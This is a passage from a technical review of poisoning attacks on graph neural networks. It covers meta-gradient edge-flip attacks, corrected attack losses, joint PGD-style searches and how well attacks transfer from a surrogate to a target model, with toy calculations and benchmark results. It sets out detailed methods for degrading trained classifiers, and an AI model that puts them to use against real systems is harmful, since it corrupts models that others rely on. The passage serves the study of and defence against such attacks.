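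The location of the flips may explain the imbalance. Only flips near labelled nodes can change the weights, so an attack that works through the weights should concentrate its flips there. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) reports that meta-gradient attacks distribute their changes unevenly between labelled and unlabelled nodes. Concentrated flips would leave the neighbourhoods of many unlabelled nodes nearly intact, and clean weights would still classify those nodes correctly. However, the experiment covers one graph at a large budget, and Zügner and Günnemann do not report the same comparison at 5%.

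### Solving the inner problem in closed form

Both unrolling and influence functions are ways around the lack of a formula for the trained weights. If the surrogate uses squared loss with a ridge penalty instead of cross-entropy, there is such a formula. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, use it for a different attack, in which the attacker leaves the graph alone and changes some of the training labels. Let $Z_L$ contain the rows of $\hat A^2X$ for the labelled nodes, and let $Y$ contain their labels, with a 1 in the column of each node's class and 0 elsewhere. The trained weights are

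$$\theta^* = (Z_L^{\top} Z_L + \lambda I)^{-1} Z_L^{\top}\, Y.$$

When only the labels change, everything in front of $Y$ is constant, so the surrogate's predictions are linear in the labels and the bilevel problem becomes single-level. Lingam and colleagues choose the labels that minimise the total score the surrogate assigns to the true classes of the test nodes. They prove that an ordinary linear programme finds the best set of changes exactly, even though each label must belong to a single class, so the attacker needs neither gradients through training nor a greedy search.

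Lingam and colleagues compared this attack with meta-gradient attacks that unroll the training of the actual target model, such as a GCN. On average, the attacks with a linear surrogate did more damage, even though the meta-gradient attacks used the target's architecture. They attribute this partly to solving the surrogate problem exactly, whereas the meta-gradient attacks were difficult to optimise. They note that meta-gradients had been more successful in attacks on edges and features, so the ranking may not carry over to edge flips.

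The closed form introduces its own error because it relies on squared loss, while the owner usually trains with cross-entropy. On Cora-ML, Lingam and colleagues computed the best attack for the squared-loss surrogate and then trained models on the poisoned labels with each loss. With 5% of the labels changed, the model trained with cross-entropy was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with squared loss. With 30% changed, the gap was 9.9 points. The attack had exploited peculiarities of the surrogate that the target did not share. Restricting the attacker to swaps between two classes reduced the gap to about two points or less at every budget, and these restricted attacks were often stronger than the unrestricted ones after the owner had tuned the model.

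Edge flips are harder to handle this way because they change $Z_L$, including inside the inverse. The predictions are no longer linear in the attacker's choices, and the linear programme does not apply. An attacker could still use the formula to evaluate each flip in full instead of extrapolating from a derivative. The toy model has squared loss, so its trained weight is

$$w^*(a) = \frac{2-a}{2+(1-a)^2},$$

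and substituting $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ gives $2/3$ and $1/2$, the exact change of $-1/6$. On Cora-ML, the ridge solution can be rewritten as a linear system with one equation per labelled node, or 281 in all. That is quick to solve once, but the attacker would need to solve a different system for every candidate that changes a labelled node's representation.

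## Why can the gradient pick the wrong edge?

An attacker can choose poor edges even when the surrogate has the same architecture and training procedure as the target. A meta-gradient is a derivative, so it describes a very small change to an edge, while a flip adds or removes the whole edge. The meta-gradient also comes from a single training run with random starting weights. The attack loss can direct flips towards nodes that the model already misclassifies, and an attacker who scores flips one at a time will miss edges that do harm only in combination. Researchers have proposed corrections for all of these errors, but some performed much worse when another group tested them.

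### A flip is not a small change

The table shows how the trained weight in the one-weight model and its derivative change as the entry $a$ for the candidate edge increases from 0 to 1.

| Entry $a$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained weight | 0.667 | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.500 |
| Derivative | +0.111 | +0.010 | −0.148 | −0.338 | −0.500 |

The weight rises at first, peaks near $a = 0.27$, and then falls well below its starting value. For a test node with label 1 and representation 1, a higher weight means a lower loss. Inserting the edge should lower that loss by 0.037 according to the derivative at $a = 0$, but it actually raises the loss by 0.069. Metattack would give the edge a negative score and never choose it.

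The weight first rises because the edge has two opposing effects on node $t$. Slightly shrinking the node's representation moves its prediction further below 1, so training raises the weight to compensate. But a smaller representation also reduces the node's influence on the weight. At $w = 2/3$, the upward push from $t$ grows from 0.333 at $a = 0$ to 0.375 at $a = 0.25$, then falls to 0 at $a = 1$.

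An influence function gets the sign right here because it compares the training gradients before and after the flip. The derivative can also overestimate the size of a change. If the edge already exists and the attacker considers deleting it, the derivative at $a = 1$ gives an estimated change of $+1/2$ in the weight, three times the true change of $+1/6$.

### Gradients along the way

One remedy is to average the derivative over the whole flip. If $L(a)$ is the attack loss after training on a graph with entry $a$, then

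$$L(1) - L(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{dL}{da}\,da,$$

so the average derivative is exactly the effect of the insertion. A few samples can be enough. Averaging the five derivatives in the table, with half weight on the two endpoints, gives a change in the weight of −0.168, very close to the true −0.167.

Averages of this kind, called integrated gradients, were first used to explain the predictions of neural networks. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) applied them to edge flips because ordinary gradients are inaccurate on graphs. But one backward pass no longer covers every pair of nodes, because each pair needs its own intermediate graphs. Five samples for each of Cora-ML's 3.9 million pairs would take almost 20 million backward passes.

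*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this computation with an attack called AtkSE. Before each flip, AtkSE discards every pair whose gradient has the wrong sign, keeps the 64 pairs with the largest gradients, and samples the gradient with each pair's entry set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It changes the entries of 16 candidates at a time, so the sampling takes 20 backward passes. Changing them together introduces a small error if two candidates in a batch share a node, which is unlikely when there are millions of pairs.

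However, they do not retrain the surrogate at the intermediate values. With the weights fixed, the integral equals the change in attack loss measured by a forward pass on the flipped graph, which is the propagation effect. The sampling therefore corrects the estimate of that effect but ignores how the parameter shift varies along the flip. Sampling would not help in the toy model, where the test node's representation doesn't depend on the edge and the whole effect comes from the parameter shift. The edge would also not reach the sampling stage, because its gradient at $a = 0$ has the wrong sign.

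Sampling still seems to help somewhat. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient along the flip for four edges, and the starting value was above the average for three of them and below it for the fourth. Removing candidate selection and sampling from AtkSE weakened the attack, raising the accuracy of a poisoned GCN by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on four graphs. When the target was GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +2.0 points.

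### Random starting weights

Even an exact gradient describes only one training run. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph with different starting weights and recorded the gradient for two edges. It averaged about 0.004 for the first edge and 0.007 for the second, and attacking the second did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained only once might choose the less damaging edge.

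If each gradient has a standard deviation of 0.003 and the two vary independently, a single training run would rank them in the wrong order 24% of the time. The problem is worse with millions of candidates, because the edge with the highest score is likely to be one whose gradient is unusually high by chance.

The obvious solution is to train several surrogates and average their gradients. Averaging over nine runs would reduce the error rate in this example to under 2%, but it would also make the attack nine times as slow. AtkSE uses momentum instead. If $g_t$ is the gradient matrix before flip $t$, the attacker ranks candidates by

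$$G_t = g_t + 0.8\,G_{t-1}.$$

The attacker trains a new surrogate after every flip anyway, so reusing the old gradients takes almost no extra computation. If the graph stayed the same, this weighted sum would eventually reduce the relative noise as much as averaging nine surrogates. But each flip changes the graph, and the older gradients were computed before the latest flips. They may therefore lead the attacker to keep attacking a neighbourhood it has just damaged.

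AtkSE also averages the gradient over five copies of the graph with slight random noise added to the node features. Liu and colleagues avoid adding noise to the edges because most pairs of nodes belong to different classes, so the noise would mainly connect dissimilar nodes. Removing momentum raised a poisoned GCN's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and removing the feature noise raised it by 0.5 to 1.1. Liu and colleagues consider momentum the most important of their corrections, but the differences between the three are small.

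### Losses that waste the budget

An attacker wants to change as many predictions as possible, but accuracy has no useful gradient, so most attacks maximise cross-entropy instead. For a node with probability $p$ on its correct class (or its predicted class, if the attacker lacks the label), the cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, and its slope has magnitude $1/p$. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two classes. One edge flip lowers a node's probability from 0.7 to 0.2, while a neighbour's is 0.6. The first node is already misclassified, so the attacker should move on to the neighbour, but cross-entropy gives the first node a weight of 5 and the neighbour only 1.7. Each further flip lowers the first node's probability and increases its weight again.

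Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found the same problem in evasion attacks. On large graphs, cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. When they changed 1% of Pubmed's edges to attack a one-layer GCN, much of the budget went to nodes the model had already misclassified.

They propose that a good attack loss should ignore misclassified nodes and favour correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary, since those should need the fewest flips. They prove that attacking the nodes closest to the boundary first misclassifies as many as possible under two assumptions. The nodes must not affect one another, and the number of flips a node needs must depend only on its margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Both assumptions are simplifications. The first is plausible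 for a small evasion budget on a large graph, but fails in a poisoning attack because retraining changes the weights that all nodes share.

Several losses come closer to this ideal than cross-entropy. Let $m$ be the margin in logits, the scores before the softmax. For a node in a two-class problem, the table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

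| Loss to maximise | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, $-\ln p$ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $\min(-m, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh margin, $\tanh(-m)$ | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| GraD, $-p$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Cross-entropy gives a badly misclassified node nine times the weight of a confidently correct one. The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, gives no weight to misclassified nodes and equal weight to all correctly classified ones, so an attacker could use the whole budget on confidently correct nodes without changing any predictions.

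Masked cross-entropy leaves out misclassified nodes. When there are two classes, it has both of the properties that Geisler and colleagues want. It made their greedy attack more than three times as strong, but hardly improved an attack that adjusts all its flips together. In the second attack, a node that has just crossed the boundary no longer contributes to the gradient. The attacker then reduces the flips that moved it, and the node returns to its correct class. The tanh margin avoids this because its gradient keeps pushing a node until it is some distance past the boundary.

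GraD, the attack in the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, lowers the sum of the probabilities $p$. This cancels the factor $1/p$, so the gradient is largest for nodes of medium confidence. GraD is otherwise almost the same as Metattack with predicted labels (Meta-Self). In graphs altered by Meta-Self, many nodes had either very high or very low confidence. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes, which suggests that it spreads the budget more widely.

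The sum of probabilities is still only a substitute for accuracy. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.95 to 0.75 on ten nodes reduces the sum by 2, and so does lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 on four nodes. With two classes, only the second change alters any predictions.

With a 5% budget, GraD reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for Meta-Self. It also outperformed Meta-Self against other architectures, though less consistently. On Cora, accuracy fell to 74.1% for a graph attention network (GAT) and 70.6% for GraphSAGE, compared with 77.5% and 74.9% under Meta-Self. On Citeseer, GraD was only 0.2 points better against the GAT. On PolBlogs, it lowered the GAT's accuracy to 70.8%, compared with 83.4% for Meta-Self, but did 1.9 points worse than Meta-Self against GraphSAGE.

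### Flips concentrated at labelled nodes

Changing the attack loss does not stop meta-gradient attacks from concentrating on labelled nodes. In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues counted the edge flips on Citeseer, with a budget of 5% and labels on 10% of the nodes. Of Metattack's roughly 183 flips, on average 177.5 involved one labelled and one unlabelled node, and 0.5 involved two unlabelled nodes, although about 81% of all node pairs are of the second kind. GraD, which uses a different attack loss, had almost the same distribution. In an attack with fixed weights, by contrast, about two thirds of the flips were between unlabelled nodes.

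The parameter shift is responsible, because only flips near labelled nodes can change the weights. Yoon and colleagues measured the two parts of the meta-gradient separately. The direct effect on predictions was about the same size for all kinds of node pairs, while the effect on the training gradient was much larger for pairs that included a labelled node. When they gave the surrogate more labelled nodes, the flips were spread more evenly.

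They call this preference for edges near labelled nodes a bias, but much of it may be correct, because the owner's training run depends on the same labelled nodes. When Yoon and colleagues removed the parameter-shift term by fixing the surrogate's weights, more flips fell between unlabelled nodes and the attack became much weaker. A better argument for bias is that the attack almost never chooses pairs of unlabelled nodes, and at least a few of those might do more harm than the last edges it picks near labelled nodes.

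The Metacon attack keeps the meta-gradient but also trains the surrogate on unlabelled nodes. The attacker makes a second copy of the graph with some edges dropped at random and adds a contrastive loss to the usual cross-entropy. In one version, Metacon-S, this loss rewards the surrogate for giving the same node similar predictions in both copies and different nodes different predictions. The loss compares every pair of nodes, which raised memory use on Cora from 5.5 to 22.4 gigabytes.

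Metacon-D, a version that uses less memory, needs 6.3 gigabytes. It also keeps a node's two predictions close together, but then works on the columns of the prediction matrix, which has one column for each class. It keeps the values in each column from becoming too similar across nodes and reduces the correlation between columns.

Including unlabelled nodes is not enough. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with one that trains the surrogate to predict edges, the attack did less damage than Metattack on three of four graphs. They argue that the extra loss must serve the same purpose as node classification. They prove that, for a linear GCN, the loss in Metacon-S is an upper bound on cross-entropy if the classes are balanced and the average predictions on both copies are equal.

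### The corrections tested again

Yoon and colleagues also reran AtkSE and GraD with the attacks' original code. The table compares the new results with those Liu and colleagues first published. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a GCN trained on the altered graph, with a budget of 5%.

| Tests | Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
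| | Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| | AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| | GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 69.5 |
| Rerun | None | 83.6 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 95.0 |
| | Meta-Self | 76.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| | AtkSE | 79.5 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| | GraD | 76.8 | 76.1 | 66.4 | 75.1 |
| | Metacon-D | 75.3 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 |

In the original tests, both attacks beat Meta-Self on all four graphs. In the rerun, AtkSE was weaker than Meta-Self on every graph, and GraD was about as strong except on PolBlogs, where it led by 1.5 points. The data may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results, because Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected part of each graph, which leaves out more than a third of Citeseer's nodes. But it can't explain the difference on PolBlogs, where both groups used a graph with 1,222 nodes and 16,714 edges. It is therefore uncertain whether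 either correction helps.

Metacon's advantage over Meta-Self is modest, 0.7 to 2.0 points for Metacon-D, and the standard deviations over five runs are often about one point. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon's settings by grid search but ran the other attacks with their published settings. One tuned setting is the weight on the contrastive loss, and a weight of zero gives Metattack, so tuning alone could account for some of the gain.

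Against other architectures, Metacon did best on Citeseer, where Metacon-D lowered the GAT's accuracy to 66.8%, compared with 69.1% for Meta-Self. On PolBlogs, Metacon did slightly worse than Meta-Self against both the GAT and GraphSAGE.

The results on defended models are weaker still. Yoon and colleagues tested three: GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features; RGCN, which gives less weight to uncertain features; and ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains. On Cora, Metacon-D reduced RGCN's accuracy to 74.2%, and Meta-Self reduced it to 75.6%. For the other two defences, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.2 points, and neither attack lowered ProGNN's accuracy by as much as one point. This is little support for the claim that Metacon's flips are harder to defend against.

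### Flips that only work together

Metattack commits to one flip at a time, which can fail even when each flip is scored exactly. Suppose two candidate edges in the toy model each cancel half of node $t$'s feature, so that its representation is $1 - (a_1 + a_2)/2$. Inserting either edge alone gives a representation of $\tfrac12$ and leaves the trained weight at exactly $2/3$, but inserting both gives 0 and lowers the weight to $\tfrac12$. An attacker who retrained the model for every single flip would see no harm from either edge and miss the pair.

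In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead adjust all the flips together. They give each pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of flipping that pair. They optimize these numbers with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to all the numbers, moves them in the direction that does more harm, and projects them back into the budget.

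The projection limits every number to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still above the budget $\Delta$, it goes back to the original numbers, subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from each and then limits them, choosing $\mu$ so that the results add up to $\Delta$. For example, with a budget of 1 and numbers of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, $\mu$ is 0.25 and the result is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Candidates with low numbers can drop to 0, but later gradient steps can raise them again.

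PGD doesn't always find the best combination either. If both entries in the two-edge example start at 0, their gradients point the wrong way and the projection keeps them at 0. If both start at 0.3, they are past the peak in the trained weight, and an attacker who differentiates through training will increase them until both edges are in the graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report a similar problem on real graphs in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. Starting from zero sometimes prevented convergence, so they also started from flips found by attacking a different model.

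The attacker must finally turn the probabilities into actual flips. Xu and colleagues draw several random sets of flips and keep the most harmful one within the budget. The loss on the resulting graph may be quite different from the loss on the fractional one. In the original toy model, an attacker who wants to raise the weight does best with a fractional entry of about 0.27, which gives a weight of 0.683. A real graph either omits the edge, which gives 0.667, or includes it, which gives 0.5, so the attacker cannot reach 0.683.

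Basic PGD keeps the model's weights fixed, so it ignores the parameter shift. Xu and colleagues also propose a version for models that the owner will retrain. In this version, the attacker alternates between updating the weights and the flips, but the gradient for the flips still treats the current weights as constants. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, this version is weaker than training a model on a graph that an evasion attack has altered.

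In the rerun by Yoon and colleagues, a GCN trained on Cora after a PGD attack with cross-entropy loss had an accuracy of 83.7%, no lower than on the clean graph. PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 80.6%, and Metattack reduced it to 76.9%. In these poisoning tests, a greedy attack that accounts for the parameter shift was much stronger than a joint search that holds the weights fixed.

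### Block sampling and Meta-PGD

PGD also needs a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that such an attack takes about 20 gigabytes of memory on Pubmed. Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time.

1. The attacker draws a block of $b$ pairs at random and sets their flip probabilities to zero.
2. One gradient step and one projection update the probabilities in the block.
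3. The attacker keeps the pairs with non-zero probabilities and replaces the others with new random pairs. If more than half are non-zero, the attacker drops the lowest of them so that half the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining probabilities, and draws the final flips from them.

The extra memory grows with the block size instead of the square of the number of nodes, so Geisler and colleagues could attack the overall accuracy of models on graphs with up to 2.5 million nodes. On small graphs, PRBCD did about as much damage as ordinary PGD over a wide range of block sizes, but block size mattered more on larger graphs.

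The attacker may never consider most of the node pairs. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses blocks of three million pairs and 400 rounds for arXiv, a citation graph with about 170,000 nodes. Even if every round drew a new block, the attack would examine only 8% of the 14 billion pairs. Random sampling works as long as many edges are nearly as harmful as the best one, because a random block will then contain plenty of them, but it would work less well if the damage depended on a few particular edges.

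Mujkanovic and colleagues' Meta-PGD attack combines PGD with meta-gradients to account for the parameter shift. At every step, the attacker trains a model on the graph with fractional edges, differentiates through the training run, and then updates and projects the flip probabilities. After the last step, the attacker draws 100 sets of flips within the budget and keeps the one with the highest attack loss. This loss is mostly the tanh margin or a margin between probabilities, because cross-entropy would waste part of the budget here too.

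Unlike Metattack, Meta-PGD can undo an early choice when later gradients no longer support it. The number of training runs Meta-PGD needs depends on the number of steps, not flips, which is an advantage for large budgets. But a single Metattack run also gives the attack for every smaller budget, while Meta-PGD has to start again for each one. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD was often the stronger attack.

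Meta-PGD is still subject to the other errors. It follows derivatives, so it can get stuck where they point the wrong way, and its gradients come from models trained on graphs with fractional edges, which the graph's owner will never use. Random starting weights also affect it, and Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes found it useful to control the randomness in the training runs. Meta-PGD also needs memory for every pair of nodes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) addresses this limit by using PRBCD's random blocks instead of the full matrix.

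## What happens when the surrogate differs from the target model?

A gray-box attacker computes every score on a surrogate, but the owner trains a different model. For a given set of flips, let $\hat D_{\text{sur}}$ be the damage the attacker predicts on the surrogate, $D_{\text{sur}}$ the damage the surrogate actually suffers after retraining on the altered graph, and $D_{\text{tgt}}$ the damage to the target. Then

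$$D_{\text{tgt}} = \hat D_{\text{sur}} + \big(D_{\text{sur}} - \hat D_{\text{sur}}\big) + \big(D_{\text{tgt}} - D_{\text{sur}}\big).$$

This holds for any pair of models, because everything on the right except $D_{\text{tgt}}$ cancels. The first bracket is the prediction error, which an attacker with unlimited computing time could remove by retraining the surrogate for every candidate. The second bracket is the mismatch between the two models, and retraining does not reduce it.

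Most experiments report only the target's accuracy on the altered graph, which gives $D_{\text{tgt}}$. When an attack does little harm, readers can't tell from this figure alone whether the attacker predicted badly, chose an unsuitable surrogate, or both.

### The toy model with a different target

In the one-weight model, inserting the edge cancels node $t$'s feature, and the trained weight falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$. Suppose now that the target gives the new edge only half the weight, as an attention mechanism might if the new neighbour looks unlike $t$. The representation $z_t$ is then $1/2$ instead of 0, and the retrained weight is

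$$w = \frac{1 + \tfrac12}{1 + \tfrac14 + 1} = \frac23,$$

exactly what it was without the edge. The edit that harmed the surrogate does nothing to the target.

The influence function predicted that the surrogate's loss on the test node would rise by 0.037, but it actually rose by 0.069. The identity is then $0 = 0.037 + 0.032 - 0.069$. If the attacker had retrained the surrogate to get an exact prediction, it would be $0 = 0.069 + 0 - 0.069$. The attacker would have been more confident in the edit, but the target's loss still would not have changed.

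If the target gives the edge a quarter of its full weight, the trained weight rises to 0.683 and the test loss falls by 0.005, so the attack slightly improves the model. If it gives the edge three quarters of its full weight, the test loss rises by 0.022, about a third of the surrogate's increase.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The most direct reason an attack transfers poorly is that the target uses a different aggregation rule. A GCN weights an edge by the degrees of its endpoints, whereas a GAT learns the weight from their features. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately, so it can still use them when the neighbours are misleading. In the extreme case, the target is a plain neural network that ignores edges, so edge changes that damage the surrogate have no effect on it.

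*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) tests evasion attacks on Cora-ML and includes a plain network that ignores the graph. That network's accuracy stayed at 65.0% for every budget. The GCN fell from 85.0% to 76.0% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges, and to 62.1% at 20%, below the plain network. APPNP, which classifies each node from its features and then averages these predictions over the graph, fell almost as far, from 86.3% to 78.0% and 64.4%. The GCN and APPNP aggregate differently, but both average over neighbours, which seems to be enough for the attack to transfer. Since the weights were fixed, the test doesn't show how differently the two would respond to retraining.

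Attacks can also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared several standard architectures as sources and found that attacks computed on a GAT transferred best, while those computed on other models generally transferred weakly. If this also holds for untargeted poisoning, the SGC is a convenient surrogate but not the best one.

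Depth matters because a flip reaches one hop further with each layer. If the nearest labelled node is two hops from the flip, the flip changes the weights that a two-layer surrogate learns but not those that a one-layer target learns, because no labelled node's representation changes in the target. In a three-layer target, the flip may also reach labelled nodes that were not included in the surrogate's score.

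The nonlinearity seems to matter less, at least between the GCN and the SGC. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) computed two evasion and two poisoning attacks on a GCN trained on Cora and applied the same edge flips to an SGC. With a budget that appears to be 15% of the edges, the GCN's accuracy fell from 84% to between 63% and 73%, depending on the attack. The SGC's accuracy was 2 or 3 points higher under each attack. Transfer also works in the opposite direction, from SGC to GCN, which Metattack needs. The influence attack by Chen and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 8.3 points this way.

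An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly can still get the training settings wrong. With a ridge term of strength $\lambda$, inserting the edge in the toy model changes the trained weight by

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda} - \frac{2}{2+\lambda} = -\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(2+\lambda)}.$$

This is $-0.167$ at $\lambda = 1$ and $-0.043$ at $\lambda = 0.1$. Without a ridge term it is zero, because a weight of 1 then gives the best fit to the labelled nodes with or without the edge.

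Early stopping can increase the damage an attack does to the target model. If the owner starts from a weight of zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after five steps, the weight is 0.555 without the edge and 0.336 with it. The edge then raises the test loss by 0.121, compared with 0.069 for a surrogate trained to convergence.

An attacker who sees only part of the graph can also misjudge the weight of an inserted edge, because the normalisation depends on node degrees. If two nodes have two visible neighbours each, an edge inserted between them gets a weight of $1/4$ in the attacker's subgraph. If each node has six neighbours in the full graph, the edge gets only $1/8$ there. Even a target identical to the surrogate would then give the edge half the weight the attacker expected.

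### Metattack on column networks, DeepWalk and subgraphs

The 2019 Metattack paper reported the first transfer results for meta-gradients. Zügner and Günnemann computed the flips on an SGC and trained three kinds of target on the altered graphs: a GCN, a column network and DeepWalk. Column networks pass messages between neighbours, as GCNs do, but have a different architecture. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks, without using features or labels, and a logistic regression then classifies the nodes from these representations. The table gives misclassification rates (%) at a budget of 5%.

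| Graph | Attack | GCN | Column network | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora-ML | None | 16.6 | 17.3 | 20.3 |
| | DICE | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.8 |
| | Meta-Train | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| | Meta-Self | 24.5 | 20.3 | 28.1 |
| Citeseer | None | 28.5 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| | DICE | 28.9 | 29.1 | 39.1 |
| | Meta-Train | 30.3 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| | Meta-Self | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | None | 6.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
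| | DICE | 11.2 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| | Meta-Train | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.5 |
| | Meta-Self | 22.5 | 17.9 | 59.0 |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raises the column network's error by 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 points for the GCN. On the other two graphs, the column network's error rises nearly two thirds as much as the GCN's. The best attack also depends on the target. Meta-Self beats Meta-Train against the GCN on all three graphs, but Meta-Train raises the column network's error more on Cora-ML. It also does so on PolBlogs, though the difference there is within the uncertainty.

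Similar architecture is a poor guide to transfer in these results. DeepWalk has the least in common with an SGC, yet on Cora-ML the flips raise its error by 7.8 points, as much as the GCN's. On Citeseer, Meta-Self does not harm DeepWalk at all, while DICE adds 4.3 points to its error. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk's error reaches 59.0%, which is worse than guessing between the graph's two classes. PolBlogs has no node features, so all three models depend on its edges, but that does not explain why the attack harms DeepWalk so much more than the GCN.

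Targeted attacks transfer more easily to a different model. Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack's edits harmed all three target models they tested on every dataset. Any model that relies on neighbours is likely to misclassify a node when a direct attack gives it more fake neighbours than genuine ones.

When Zügner and Günnemann gave the attacker only a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10%, the flips hardly affected the GCN on Citeseer. They did raise the column network's error, from 28.3% to 31.4% on Citeseer and from 17.3% to 20.8% on Cora-ML. The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the subgraph contains every labelled node. Someone who sees only part of a real network may well lack some of the training labels.

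### Targets that use language models

These early targets describe a paper by the words it contains. Newer systems often feed its text through a language model and give the graph network the resulting embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of producing such features with three graph networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) to get 24 targets. They used existing attacks to alter the edges but not the text, trained each target on the altered graph, and repeated every experiment five times.

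The table gives the relative drop in accuracy (the loss as a percentage of clean accuracy) after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. "Word features" are the traditional ones. LLaMA-2 is a language model with seven billion parameters, E5-Large is a much smaller embedding model, and TAPE has GPT-3.5 write explanations of each text, which a smaller model then embeds. The arXiv graph consists of computer science papers from 2023 or later.

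| Features | Cora, GCN | Cora, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | arXiv, GCN | arXiv, GraphSAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word features | 7.9 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| E5-Large | 4.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| TAPE | 4.6 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

Language-model features usually reduce the damage, and so does GraphSAGE. With E5-Large and GraphSAGE together, changing a fifth of Pubmed's edges has almost no effect. But on Pubmed, LLaMA-2 features increase the damage to a GCN compared with word features, and on Cora, a poisoned GCN is less accurate with features from ModernBert, another embedding model, than with word features (72.4% against 74.6%).

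A plausible explanation is that a target with informative features relies less on its neighbours. Ma and colleagues measured how often the nearest papers in embedding space belong to the same class. On Pubmed, this share was above 90% for three of the nine feature sets, and a poisoned GCN with those features lost 7.5% to 9.0% of its accuracy. For the other six, the share was 76% to 83% and the loss was 12.6% to 16.9%. LLaMA-2 scored almost the same as word features on this measure, which fits its poor result. GraphSAGE's advantage may have a similar cause.

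The language models might also have seen the benchmark labels during their own training. To test how much this would matter, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on the arXiv graph with between 0% and 100% of the training data taken from the test set. More overlap raised accuracy but left the relative drop largely unchanged, and the advantage over word features persisted even with no overlap.

These experiments probably understate what an attacker could do. Metattack was weak even against the baseline GCN with word features, where changing 20% of Cora's edges lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, about as much as Meta-Self achieved with 5% in the tests of GraD. All the targets also seem to have received the same altered graphs, whatever features they used. If so, the attacker's surrogate did not use the embeddings, and the low damage could reflect this mismatch as much as any inherent robustness.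 Computing the attack on an SGC with the same embeddings would help distinguish these explanations.

Nettack again transferred more easily. With five flips per target node on Cora, a GCN lost 31.9% of its accuracy with embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 32.0% with word features. But on Pubmed, it lost 12.3% with the embeddings and 20.7% with word features.

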